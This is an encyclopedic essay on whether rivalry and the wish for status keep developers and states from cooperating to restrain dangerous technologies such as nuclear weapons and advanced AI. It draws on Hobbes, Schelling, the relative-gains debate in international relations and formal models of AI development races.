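# Status-seeking and rivalry as obstacles to cooperation on existentially dangerous technology

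## What is the claim that human rivalry prevents cooperation on dangerous technology?

Some technologies could kill most of humanity or wreck civilisation beyond repair, through deliberate use or by accident. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are the standard examples, and many researchers count advanced artificial intelligence among them. Everyone who shares such a danger has a reason to slow the technology, limit it or give it up. But people, firms and states often want to be ahead of others as well as safe and well off. The claim is that the desire to be ahead outweighs the reasons for restraint, so those who could build the technology will sacrifice safety in a race to develop it first, even when they know that the race endangers them all.

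The wish in question is for status, a standing in the eyes of others that one can gain only relative to them. Status is a positional good, a term from the economist Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for any good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. Bread feeds its owner just as well when the neighbours have bread too, but a championship is worth winning because the other contestants did not win it. The pessimistic case rests on the fact that an agreement to hold back can make every party safer but cannot put every party first.

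Taken apart, the argument needs five premises:

1. People want rank for its own sake, over and above the money or safety it brings.
2. A dangerous technology offers rank to whoever develops it first.
3. The wish for rank makes racing each developer's best choice, even when all of them share the danger.
4. Firms and states act on the same wish as individual people.
5. Nothing else, such as fear of ruin or a treaty with inspections, offsets the wish.

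Few people would deny the first premise outright, but how strong the wish is remains an open question. (The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think human motives are so ill suited to modern technology that they propose altering those motives.) The third premise is largely a matter of calculation. The fifth matters most, since a single reliable offset would refute it. Someone who doubts the fifth premise can still hold the weaker claim that rivalry makes cooperation harder but not impossible.

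### Gain, fear and glory

Rank is only one of the things people fight over. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave three reasons why people without a common government would live in a state of war: "competition", "diffidence" (distrust) and "glory". Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion.

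The scheme is useful because the three motives can produce the same behavior. One laboratory may rush for profit, a second because it expects a less careful competitor to get there first otherwise, and a third for the renown of being first. A share of the proceeds might satisfy the first laboratory, and verification that the competitor is keeping to an agreement might satisfy the second, but neither would do much to satisfy the third. A race by itself is therefore weak evidence for the claim, which is specifically about glory.

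Hobbes also observed that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would be content within modest bounds, but they could not survive for long on defence alone, so they have to expand too. A few glory-seekers can therefore give everyone else a reason to act out of fear. This makes the first premise easier to satisfy, because most people need not care about rank. It also makes the conclusion less bleak, because those people would stop expanding if someone could protect them from the few.

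The fourth premise requires extending the argument from persons to states, and Hobbes did this himself. He wrote that sovereigns stand at all times "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he added that sovereigns protect their subjects' work by this posture, so it does not lead to the misery of a war among individuals. That reassurance was reasonable when a fortified border protected the farms behind it, but it is weaker for a technology whose effects cross every border.

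*What Desires Are Politically Important?*, the Nobel lecture Russell (1950) gave five years after the first atomic bombs, treats rivalry as a central motive in politics. Russell argued that acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and the love of power, unlike hunger, have no natural limit. He thought rivalry much stronger than acquisitiveness, and said that a great many men "will cheerfully face impoverishment" if it brings their rivals to ruin. His example was Kaiser Wilhelm II, Queen Victoria's grandson, who watched a British naval review and supposedly thought, "I must have a Navy as good as Grandmamma's". He said that vanity "grows with what it feeds on", which would mean that no amount of status ends the contest. He concluded that people fail to act even in their own self-interest. If they did, he said, the whole human race would cooperate and there would be no more atom bombs.

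The lecture is thin evidence. Russell told anecdotes, and he was guessing at what the Kaiser thought. He also did not blame the nuclear danger on rivalry alone. He ranked the love of power above both rivalry and vanity, and he distinguished power from glory, noting that film stars have plenty of glory and little power. When he discussed the atom bomb and the "bacterial bomb", he spoke of fear in Washington and the Kremlin, which in Hobbes's terms is diffidence, and he called reducing that fear the first and essential step.

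### When one developer is enough

Rivalry over a technology matters more if the technology could devastate civilisation. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) calls a world vulnerable, roughly, if there is some level of technological development at which civilisation almost certainly gets devastated by default. The default is the present order of things, and *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a commentary on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes its features: limited capacity for preventive policing, limited capacity for global governance, and diverse motivations. The commentary also quotes Bostrom's caveat that his main purpose was not to show that the hypothesis is true.

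Two of his types differ in how much rivalry matters. In the first, which *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* labels "easy nukes", a few people could cause mass destruction with a tool that is simple to use. An essay in Aeon lists possible motives, including revenge, extortion and delusion. Such people would hardly need to want status, and an agreement among governments would help only if the governments could also police individuals. In the second type, "safe first strike", powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, since whoever strikes first gains a decisive advantage. The closest historical parallel is the nuclear arms race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had together built up more than 60,000 warheads by 1986, according to the Aeon essay. The claim about rivalry applies most to cases like this one, where a few capable competitors watch each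 other closely.

Even if all developers mean well, one may be enough to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group whose members want only the common good and can each launch a project alone. If they all follow their own judgment, someone launches the project more often than is best for the group. For example, suppose a project is in fact too dangerous, and each of ten developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

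*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that rational agents would not behave like this. A developer who cares only about the outcome should notice that her choice matters only if all the others have held back, which is a reason to doubt her own judgment. The objection is sound for people who share a goal. It applies less well to competitors, because a developer who wants to be first may see the others' hesitation as an opportunity. The curse also shows that dangerous projects can go ahead without status-seeking, so a failure of restraint is not automatically evidence for the claim.

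### The games that rivals might be playing

The third premise, that racing is each developer's best choice, is a claim in game theory, the study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. A best reply is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others choose. If everyone else drives on the right, the best reply is to drive on the right. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best reply to the others'. A game can have several equilibria, as driving does, since everyone could keep to the right or everyone could keep to the left.

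In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always an equal loss for the other. In chess, for example, no bargain could leave both players better off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that the field's founding work, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, concentrated on zero-sum games, while many of the games that theorists now discuss mix conflict with coordination. A zero-sum belief is the belief that a situation is zero-sum, whether or not it is.

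The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a simple example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide separately whether to give their cap to the other. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. Each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does, so both keep their caps and end with 1 each, when an exchange would have given them 2 each.

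An assurance game differs in that each player does best by matching the other, cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. For example, two neighbours could clear a fallen tree from their road together, or each could stay at home and do a smaller job alone. Both like the cleared road best, and the worst result for either is to be at the tree alone. Philosophers usually tell this story about two hunters and a stag, after a passage in Rousseau, and the payoffs below are the ones the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for the hunters.

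| Game and own choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Caps: hand over (cooperate) | 2 | 0 |
| Caps: keep (defect) | 3 | 1 |
| Tree: turn up (cooperate) | 4 | 0 |
| Tree: stay at home (defect) | 3 | 3 |

A neighbour who thinks the other will turn up with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 4*p* from going and a guaranteed 3 from staying home. Going is better only if *p* is above three quarters. Two people who both want the road clear, and who bear each other no ill will, may therefore stay home because each is not sure enough that the other will come.

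If restraint is cooperation and racing is defection, whether and how developers can agree on restraint depends on which game they are in. In an assurance game, the obstacle is doubt about the other side, which credible information may remove. In a prisoner's dilemma, information is not enough, because each side would race even if it fully trusted the other, so an agreement needs some penalty for cheating. In a zero-sum game, no agreement can benefit both sides. The third premise is, in effect, that the wish for rank moves developers from the assurance game into one of the other two.

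The philosopher Philip Pettit drew attention to a further difficulty for larger groups. In many group dilemmas, a cheat merely benefits from what others contribute, but a country that keeps its weapons while the rest disarm can subjugate them and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. Hobbes had already argued that a man should be willing to give up his right to all things when others are willing too, but has no reason to do so if they are not, since he would only expose himself to attack.

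### The case for common interest

The opposing claim is that shared danger gives even bitter rivals something to agree about. The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic case for it at the height of the Cold War, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that pure conflict would arise only in a war of complete extermination. In nearly every other conflict, some outcomes are worse for both sides than others, and each side can gain by avoiding them. Two drivers who meet at a crossing disagree about who should go first, but neither wants to collide. Rivals can have this kind of common interest without liking each other or sharing any values. Even deterrence depends on it, because a threat works only on an opponent who would also prefer to avoid the fight.

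The idea that one relationship can consist of both conflict and common interest was less obvious than it sounds. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British Labour minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey had known that the two could exist side by side, but until he read Schelling he had thought of them as separable. The counter-claim also has some historical support, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed limits on nuclear arms while they were still enemies.

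Schelling argued that two sides can fight even when both prefer peace. He described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, yet each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. To model this fear, he gave each side a payoff of 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for being the victim. This is an assurance game, in which attacking is worthwhile only if the other side attacks. He then added a known chance that each side will attack anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, a policy of holding back has an expected payoff of 0.64 and attacking has one of 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 per cent the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking becomes the better choice once the chance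 exceeds 50 per cent. Neither side in this model cares about rank, so fear of being attacked is the only reason to choose to attack.

The model also implies a remedy that a pure status-seeker would find perverse. Schelling compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a state may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to attack by surprise.

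Whether real rivals would accept such a bargain depends on what they want. Schelling defined winning as gaining by one's own value system, "not winning relative to one's adversary", but he left open what that value system contains. A government that cares mainly about survival can win while its rival wins too. If it cares mainly about its lead, a gain by its own standards is largely a gain over its adversary, and the padlock seems to help the enemy. Schelling's argument therefore shows that rivals can have a common interest in avoiding disaster, but its strength in a given case depends on how heavily they weigh being ahead against being safe.

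## What happens to a shared danger when each side wants to be ahead?

The simplest way to put rivalry into a player's value system is to subtract part of the rival's payoff from the player's own:

utility = own payoff − *w* × rival's payoff

The rivalry weight, *w*, measures how much the player minds a rival's gain. At *w* = 0 the player is indifferent to what the rival gets, and at *w* = 1 only the difference between them counts. Between these values, the player will accept some loss to hold the rival back. With *w* = 0.5, for instance, the player will give up almost 1 unit to take 2 away from the rival, which is spite in the strict sense.

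Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. If both hold back, each gets 6 and there is no catastrophe. If only one races, there is a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0; otherwise, the racer gets 8 and the other gets 3. If both race, the chance of catastrophe rises to 60 per cent; otherwise, each gets 5. These invented numbers represent a technology where a lone racer does well if nothing goes wrong, and a second racer adds to the danger.

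If only one player races, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and its rival's is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If both race, each player's expected payoff is 0.4 × 5 = 2. The table gives one player's expected utility at three values of *w*.

| Own choice, rival's choice | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain, restrain | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Race, restrain | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Restrain, race | 1.8 | −0.6 | −3 |
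| Race, race | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Without rivalry this is an assurance game, in which each developer does best by matching the other. If the other holds back, holding back has a payoff of 6 and racing 4.8. If the other races, racing has a payoff of 2 and holding back 1.8. Cooperation is easy to reach in this game, because a developer should hold back if the chance that the other will do so is better than one in seven.

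Rivalry changes the comparison because racing against a restrained rival raises the risk for both sides but also gives the racer a lead. Against such a rival, restraint now gives 6 − 6*w* and racing gives 4.8 − 1.8*w*, so racing is better once *w* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. Against a rival who races, racing is better at every *w*. Above 2/7, racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does. Both players would still prefer joint restraint to joint racing, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

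Weaker rivalry also undermines restraint. At *w* = 0.2, joint restraint is still an equilibrium, but a developer needs to be about 68 per cent sure that the other will hold back, up from 14 per cent. Two mildly competitive developers could therefore race out of distrust where two indifferent ones would not.

At *w* = 1 the game is zero-sum. Joint restraint and joint ruin are both ties, since 6 − 6 and 0 − 0 both equal zero. Players gain nothing from an agreement, because it can only replace one tie with another. They would also rather be ruined together than come safely second. A player who gets 3 while the rival gets 8 has a utility of 3 − 8*w*, which is below zero, the value of joint ruin, whenever *w* is above 3/8.

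A single weight is a simplification, since people may mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead. jasoncollins.blog's *Distribution* sets out a formula from behavioural economics in which the weight on the other person's payoff depends on who has more, and can turn negative for someone who is behind. For a developer who hates being behind but gets no pleasure from a lead, racing against a restrained rival is worth only 4.8, while joint restraint is worth 6, so restraint remains the best reply to restraint however strong the envy. Such envy makes trust harder to establish, but the prisoner's dilemma arises only if developers enjoy the lead itself.

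### How bad is ruin?

So far, we have assumed that a catastrophe leaves each player with a payoff of zero. That may be about right for a firm's shareholders, who can lose only what they put in, but it is a strange way to describe a government whose population might die. We therefore add a further loss *C*, which each player suffers in full in a catastrophe, whatever happens to the rival.

Suppose *C* is 7.5, somewhat more than the 6 that joint restraint is worth. The expected extra loss is then 3 if one developer races and 4.5 if both do. Against a restrained rival, restraint gives 6 − 6*w* and racing gives 1.8 − 1.8*w*, so restraint is better for any *w* below 1. Against a racer, restraint gives −1.2 − 4.8*w* and racing gives −2.5 − 2*w*, so restraint is better if *w* is below about 0.46. Below that threshold, a developer does better to hold back whatever the other does. If the other races,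 the restrained developer will probably lose, but its restraint keeps the risk at 40 per cent instead of 60. Above 0.46, both joint restraint and joint racing are equilibria, and the developers again face an assurance game.

Even with *w* fixed at 0.5, a developer's right choice depends on *C*. If *C* is below 2.25, the developer should race whatever the rival does. If *C* is between 2.25 and 8, the right choice depends on what the rival will do. If *C* is above 8, the developer should hold back whatever the rival does.

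All this assumes that a player takes no consolation in the rival's ruin. If the player also subtracts *w* times the rival's extra loss from their own, the loss that counts shrinks from *C* to (1 − *w*)*C* and vanishes at *w* = 1. With *C* at 7.5, racing is then again the better choice whatever the other does when *w* exceeds about 0.58. So the third premise of the pessimistic argument, that the wish for rank makes racing each developer's best choice, depends both on how competitive people are and on whether they regard dying alongside their rivals as a kind of draw, which few people would say of themselves. Doubting the danger is a more ordinary route to the same result, since someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will act much as if it would do little harm.

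### The relative-gains debate

In international relations, neoliberal institutionalists and realists argued over much the same question in the 1980s and 1990s. Both accepted that states exist in anarchy, meaning that no government has authority over them. Institutionalists supposed that states care mainly about absolute gains, what they themselves get, and can cooperate with the help of international institutions. Realists replied that states must also consider who gains more. Joseph Grieco made the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that states are "defensive positionalists" whose fundamental goal is to prevent others from advancing in relative capabilities. Such a state will turn down a large gain if it expects its partner to gain more.

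Grieco expressed the idea as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap. Multiplying out gives (1 + *k*)*V* − *kW*. Dividing by 1 + *k*, which doesn't change the order of preferences, gives *V* − [*k*/(1 + *k*)]*W*, so the rivalry weight *w* is *k*/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 1 means a *w* of 0.5, and the threshold of 2/7 in the worked example means a *k* of 0.4. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies. But *w* reaches 1 only if *k* is infinite, so under the formula an agreement that gives two states equal gains is always worth something to both.

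Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula is also less strict than the verbal rule that accompanies it. Suppose a state expects 25 from an arrangement and its partner expects 60. Under the verbal rule, the state should refuse because its partner gains 35 more. But if *k* is 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so under the formula it should accept.

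Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco left out what happens if there is no agreement. He wrote that a state may loathe an ally's far larger gains from an alliance and still join, because the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. The worked example shows the same effect if a binding agreement gives the leader 7 and the laggard 5, and both race without it. If ruin is worth 0, the laggard prefers the agreement only while *w* is below 0.6. If ruin is worth −7.5, the laggard prefers it at any *w* up to 1. Shared danger makes unequal terms easier to accept, provided that the parties actually expect the danger if they fail to agree.

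*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) questions whether *w* belongs among a state's preferences. In its model, states care only about their own payoffs, and their concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face. The constraint that matters is the use of force. If a state would lose little enough by fighting that it could use a lead to conquer its rivals, those rivals have to worry about unequal gains, and cooperation that would leave a gap breaks down. If states would lose too much by fighting for it to be a realistic option, they can ignore gaps and take whatever gains cooperation offers.

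A blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), explains the reasoning with an analogy from economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or one competitor among many, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market, not to a change in its goals. Similarly, how much a state worries about relative gains can be explained by its circumstances, such as whether military technology favours attack or defence. Open University's *China and the USA*, a course text, notes that many realists themselves expect the concern to be strong towards a powerful antagonist and weaker towards less threatening states.

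Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, describes how such competition can also reinforce itself. In his model, arms help a state both to deter attack and to get its way in disputes. But arming to deter is expensive, which makes the status quo less attractive and peace harder to keep. Even when states fully understand each other's aims, they spend more than they would if they could commit to limits.

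If Powell is right, much of what looks like a wish for rank is what Hobbes called diffidence, and measures that make attack harder should lower *w*. Powell's account also fits badly with the bleakest case in the worked example, because a state that minds gaps out of fear of being destroyed has no reason to count joint destruction as a tie. It should have a high *C* as well as a high *w*.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignores other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Prestige is an obvious candidate. Powell showed that states can behave as if they want rank without wanting it, but he did not show that they don't want it.

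The blog post borrows a more sweeping realist argument from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. It holds that all gains are relative, because any good worth fighting over can be divided, and a better share for one side is a worse share for the other. The post's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India to respect the existing line along their disputed border, which it counts as a relative loss for India because India wanted more. The argument seems right about territory and may be right about a technological lead, but it does not apply to the chance of catastrophe, which both sides can reduce at the same time without dividing anything.

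In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that states may seek relative gains and found that this does impede cooperation between two states. The concern matters much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less again if there are more than two competitors. Suppose that a deal would bring one state 5 and its partner 7, and that the first state cares only about relative gains. If those two are the only states, the first refuses. If there are ten states, and each compares itself with the average of the other nine, the partner's 7 raises that average by only about 0.8. The first state then comes out well ahead by accepting, and would fall behind if it refused such deals while the others made them.

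Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal answered with a further proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions. Larger numbers offer real reassurance in trade but fairly little for dangerous technology, because Snidal's result is about gains that go to particular partners. If a developer breaks a general agreement to hold back, it gains on everybody at once. If the worked example has ten developers and one races while nine restrain, with the same payoffs and risk, the racer still gets 8 and the average rival still gets 3, so the threshold remains 2/7. A larger group also makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

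Niou and Ordeshook, in *Less Filling, Tastes Great*, thought that realists and liberals were describing different equilibria of one more general game. The worked example has both kinds of equilibrium when *C* is 7.5 and *w* is above 0.46. An observer might call the developers realists if they raced and liberals if they held back, but their preferences would be the same in both cases and only their expectations of each other would differ.

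Some theoretical evidence suggests that even strong rivalry need not block agreement permanently. Ebina (2022), in a Japanese article, modelled governments that choose their negotiators and bargain repeatedly. However much the governments cared about relative gains, they could eventually reach an outcome with no further improvement possible for both. Strong concern for relative gains slowed progress, though, and left the parties with little incentive to resume negotiations, so the result is less reassuring for a technology that may advance faster than the talks.

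### Hockey helmets and the case for a common limit

Competition for rank can also give rivals a reason to want a limit. Schelling's 1973 article *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with a Newsweek passage on why professional hockey players didn't wear helmets. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had just suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick. The star Bobby Hull said the simplest reason was vanity. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, that he didn't because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all do it.

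Playing without a helmet gave a hockey player a small advantage. He had better peripheral vision and looked fearless, according to a passage by the journalist James Surowiecki in *N.H.L and fuel-economy*. But if every player takes off his helmet, none sees better or looks braver than his opponents, and all are more likely to get hurt. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that when players voted in secret, they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets. The secrecy probably mattered, since a man who wants to look fearless can hardly campaign for helmets in public. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

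The economist Robert Frank, in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), used the same reasoning to explain safety rules at work. Suppose that parents accept riskier jobs for higher pay so that they can buy a house near a better school. A good school is partly a positional good, because parents want a school that is better than most. If every family makes the same trade, house prices near the best schools rise and as many children as before end up in the bottom half of schools, so the parents have taken on more risk without gaining the advantage they wanted. Frank concluded that people who compete for rank end up with too little safety by their own standards, and that a binding limit on all of them can make them better off. His explanation holds even if everyone knows the risks and employers lack the power to impose them.

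The worked example has the same structure. At *w* = 0.5, with no further loss from ruin, both developers race and each gets a utility of 1. A limit that binds them both would give each of them 3. They need the limit because they are rivals. At *w* = 0, they could have settled on restraint if they were reasonably confident in each other. So someone can strongly want both rank and an agreement, and may sincerely support a rule against racing while racing today.

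Frank's argument assumes that people value their safety for its own sake. A hockey player who cared only about being less badly injured than his opponent would have no reason to vote for helmets, just as two developers at *w* = 1 gain nothing from an agreement. The votes suggest that the players, though fiercely competitive, also valued safety for itself. Experiments on how much people will give up to stay ahead of others can test this assumption more directly.

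Hockey is also an easy case for reasons unrelated to motives. A helmet rule leaves the order of the teams about where it was, but a freeze on a technology may lock in one side's lead, and the side that is behind may refuse it for that reason. A referee can easily see who isn't wearing a helmet and send them off. States that agree to hold back have no authority above them to enforce the agreement, and work inside a laboratory is much harder to observe.

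## Do models of technology races say that rivals must race?

The developers in the two-player worked example could only hold back or race, and their payoffs were invented. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built fuller models, in which developers choose how careful to be, differ in skill, or watch each other and adjust. Whether a model supports the third premise, that racing is each developer's best choice, depends on a few assumptions about how the race works.

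### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, and several later models start from it. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, so the larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than risk-taking.

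A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is broader than the rivalry weight *w* because it covers any reason to mind losing, whether lost profit, fear of domination or wounded pride. The model therefore does not distinguish between Hobbes's three motives.

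Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The two balance at

*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. Enmity raises danger because it makes winning worth more. Extra teams raise it because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer for its own carelessness, while the advantage from cutting a corner stays the same. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the figures are zero and 60 per cent. So even this model, in which speed always comes at the expense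 of safety, has cases where nobody cuts corners.

Knowledge of capabilities changes the result. If each team knows only its own, weak teams take risks and strong ones take fewer, and the winner is usually strong. If every team knows every capability, what counts is the gap between the best two. A leader far ahead can afford full precautions, but a leader with a close rival has to drop most of them. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

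| Conditions | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, lower enmity (µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own. In the second row, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own. More teams can reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win against more rivals.

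Under the winner rule, the smallest lead in score settles the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this rule for two states, so that a lead only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a parameter they call decisiveness. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are evenly matched cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads matter a lot. They illustrate the first effect with Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

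### Recklessness without a taste for rank

Competition can make players reckless even if they are not hostile to each other and care far more about survival than winning. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each player decides how loosely to restrict its own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown level of looseness it destroys everyone. If nobody crosses that level, player *i* wins a prize with probability *x*ᵢ^α divided by the sum of *x*^α over all players, where *x* is looseness and α measures how decisive a technical advantage is. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −1.

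A player with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival gains by relaxing them to that rival's level. This improves its chance of winning the prize without adding to the danger, which depends only on the loosest player. In equilibrium, all players are therefore equally loose. The player who values winning most sets that level, and the more cautious players match it. This is a stronger form of Hobbes's point that a few glory-seekers can pull everyone else into competition, because here one eager competitor is enough.

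Suppose two players face a risk of catastrophe that rises in proportion to looseness, and π is 0.1, so catastrophe is ten times as bad as victory is good. By Polborn's formula, the safest equilibrium carries a risk of about 7 per cent when α is 3 and about 42 per cent when α is 30. In the second case, each player has an expected payoff of −0.39. If both could commit to taking no risk and having equal odds of winning, each would have an expected payoff of 0.05. For any positive π, every player drops all restrictions once α is high enough.

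The problem disappears only if π is exactly zero. Polborn gives an example from the Manhattan Project. When Arthur Compton first heard that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, he thought Nazi slavery would be better than any chance of ending mankind. He later accepted a chance of up to roughly three in a million, so his π was tiny but positive.

The prize in this model could be money, security or renown. Players act recklessly because the contest is steep, whether or not they enjoy being ahead. That weakens the specific claim about status but makes the general prospect worse, because even people with no interest in glory could end up taking the same risks. The contest must be very steep, though. The same preferences that give a 42 per cent risk at α = 30 give a 7 per cent risk at α = 3, and nobody has measured α for a technology of this kind.

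Polborn also found that risk is highest with two players, provided that π is no more than 1. In the example with α at 30, going from two players to ten cuts the risk from 42 to 21 per cent. With more players, a slight loosening is less likely to win the prize, while death is just as bad for the player. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached the opposite conclusion in a model where firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms moves resources towards speed. Past a critical number, the firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though each expects that success would leave it worse off. These models therefore give no general rule about whether fewer competitors would be safer, because the answer depends on the details of the industry.

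A self-interested laboratory may go too fast both because it wants to win the prize and because it ignores the losses that its risk-taking inflicts on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these two causes in a model of three laboratories. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. The risk would fall to 12 per cent if speed no longer affected who won the prize, and to 33 per cent if the laboratories still competed but each counted all the harm from its own research.

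The contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common limit, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the forces. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example, then fitted the sensitivity of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. This shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. As in Polborn's model, the prize is an ordinary one, here commercial leadership.

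### When a state would rather pause

Governments can also choose to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that each either pause work on superintelligence or continue to race. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. A state that pauses can still win eventually, and if it does, its system is safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

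Four quantities determine what the states do. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states and is measured relative to a safe win, which has a value of 1. Uncertainty about what it takes to build the technology is σ, and a higher σ makes a head start or a sprint less decisive.

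Each state must decide whether to pause if the other pauses, and whether to pause if the other races. Each decision gives a threshold for *C*, and together the thresholds separate four outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to, so they face an assurance game. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. The table applies the preprint's formulas to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). A gap of 0.2 gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states pause or both race.

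| Stable outcome | Rivals level (Δ = 0) | One state ahead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Each pauses if it trusts the other to | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

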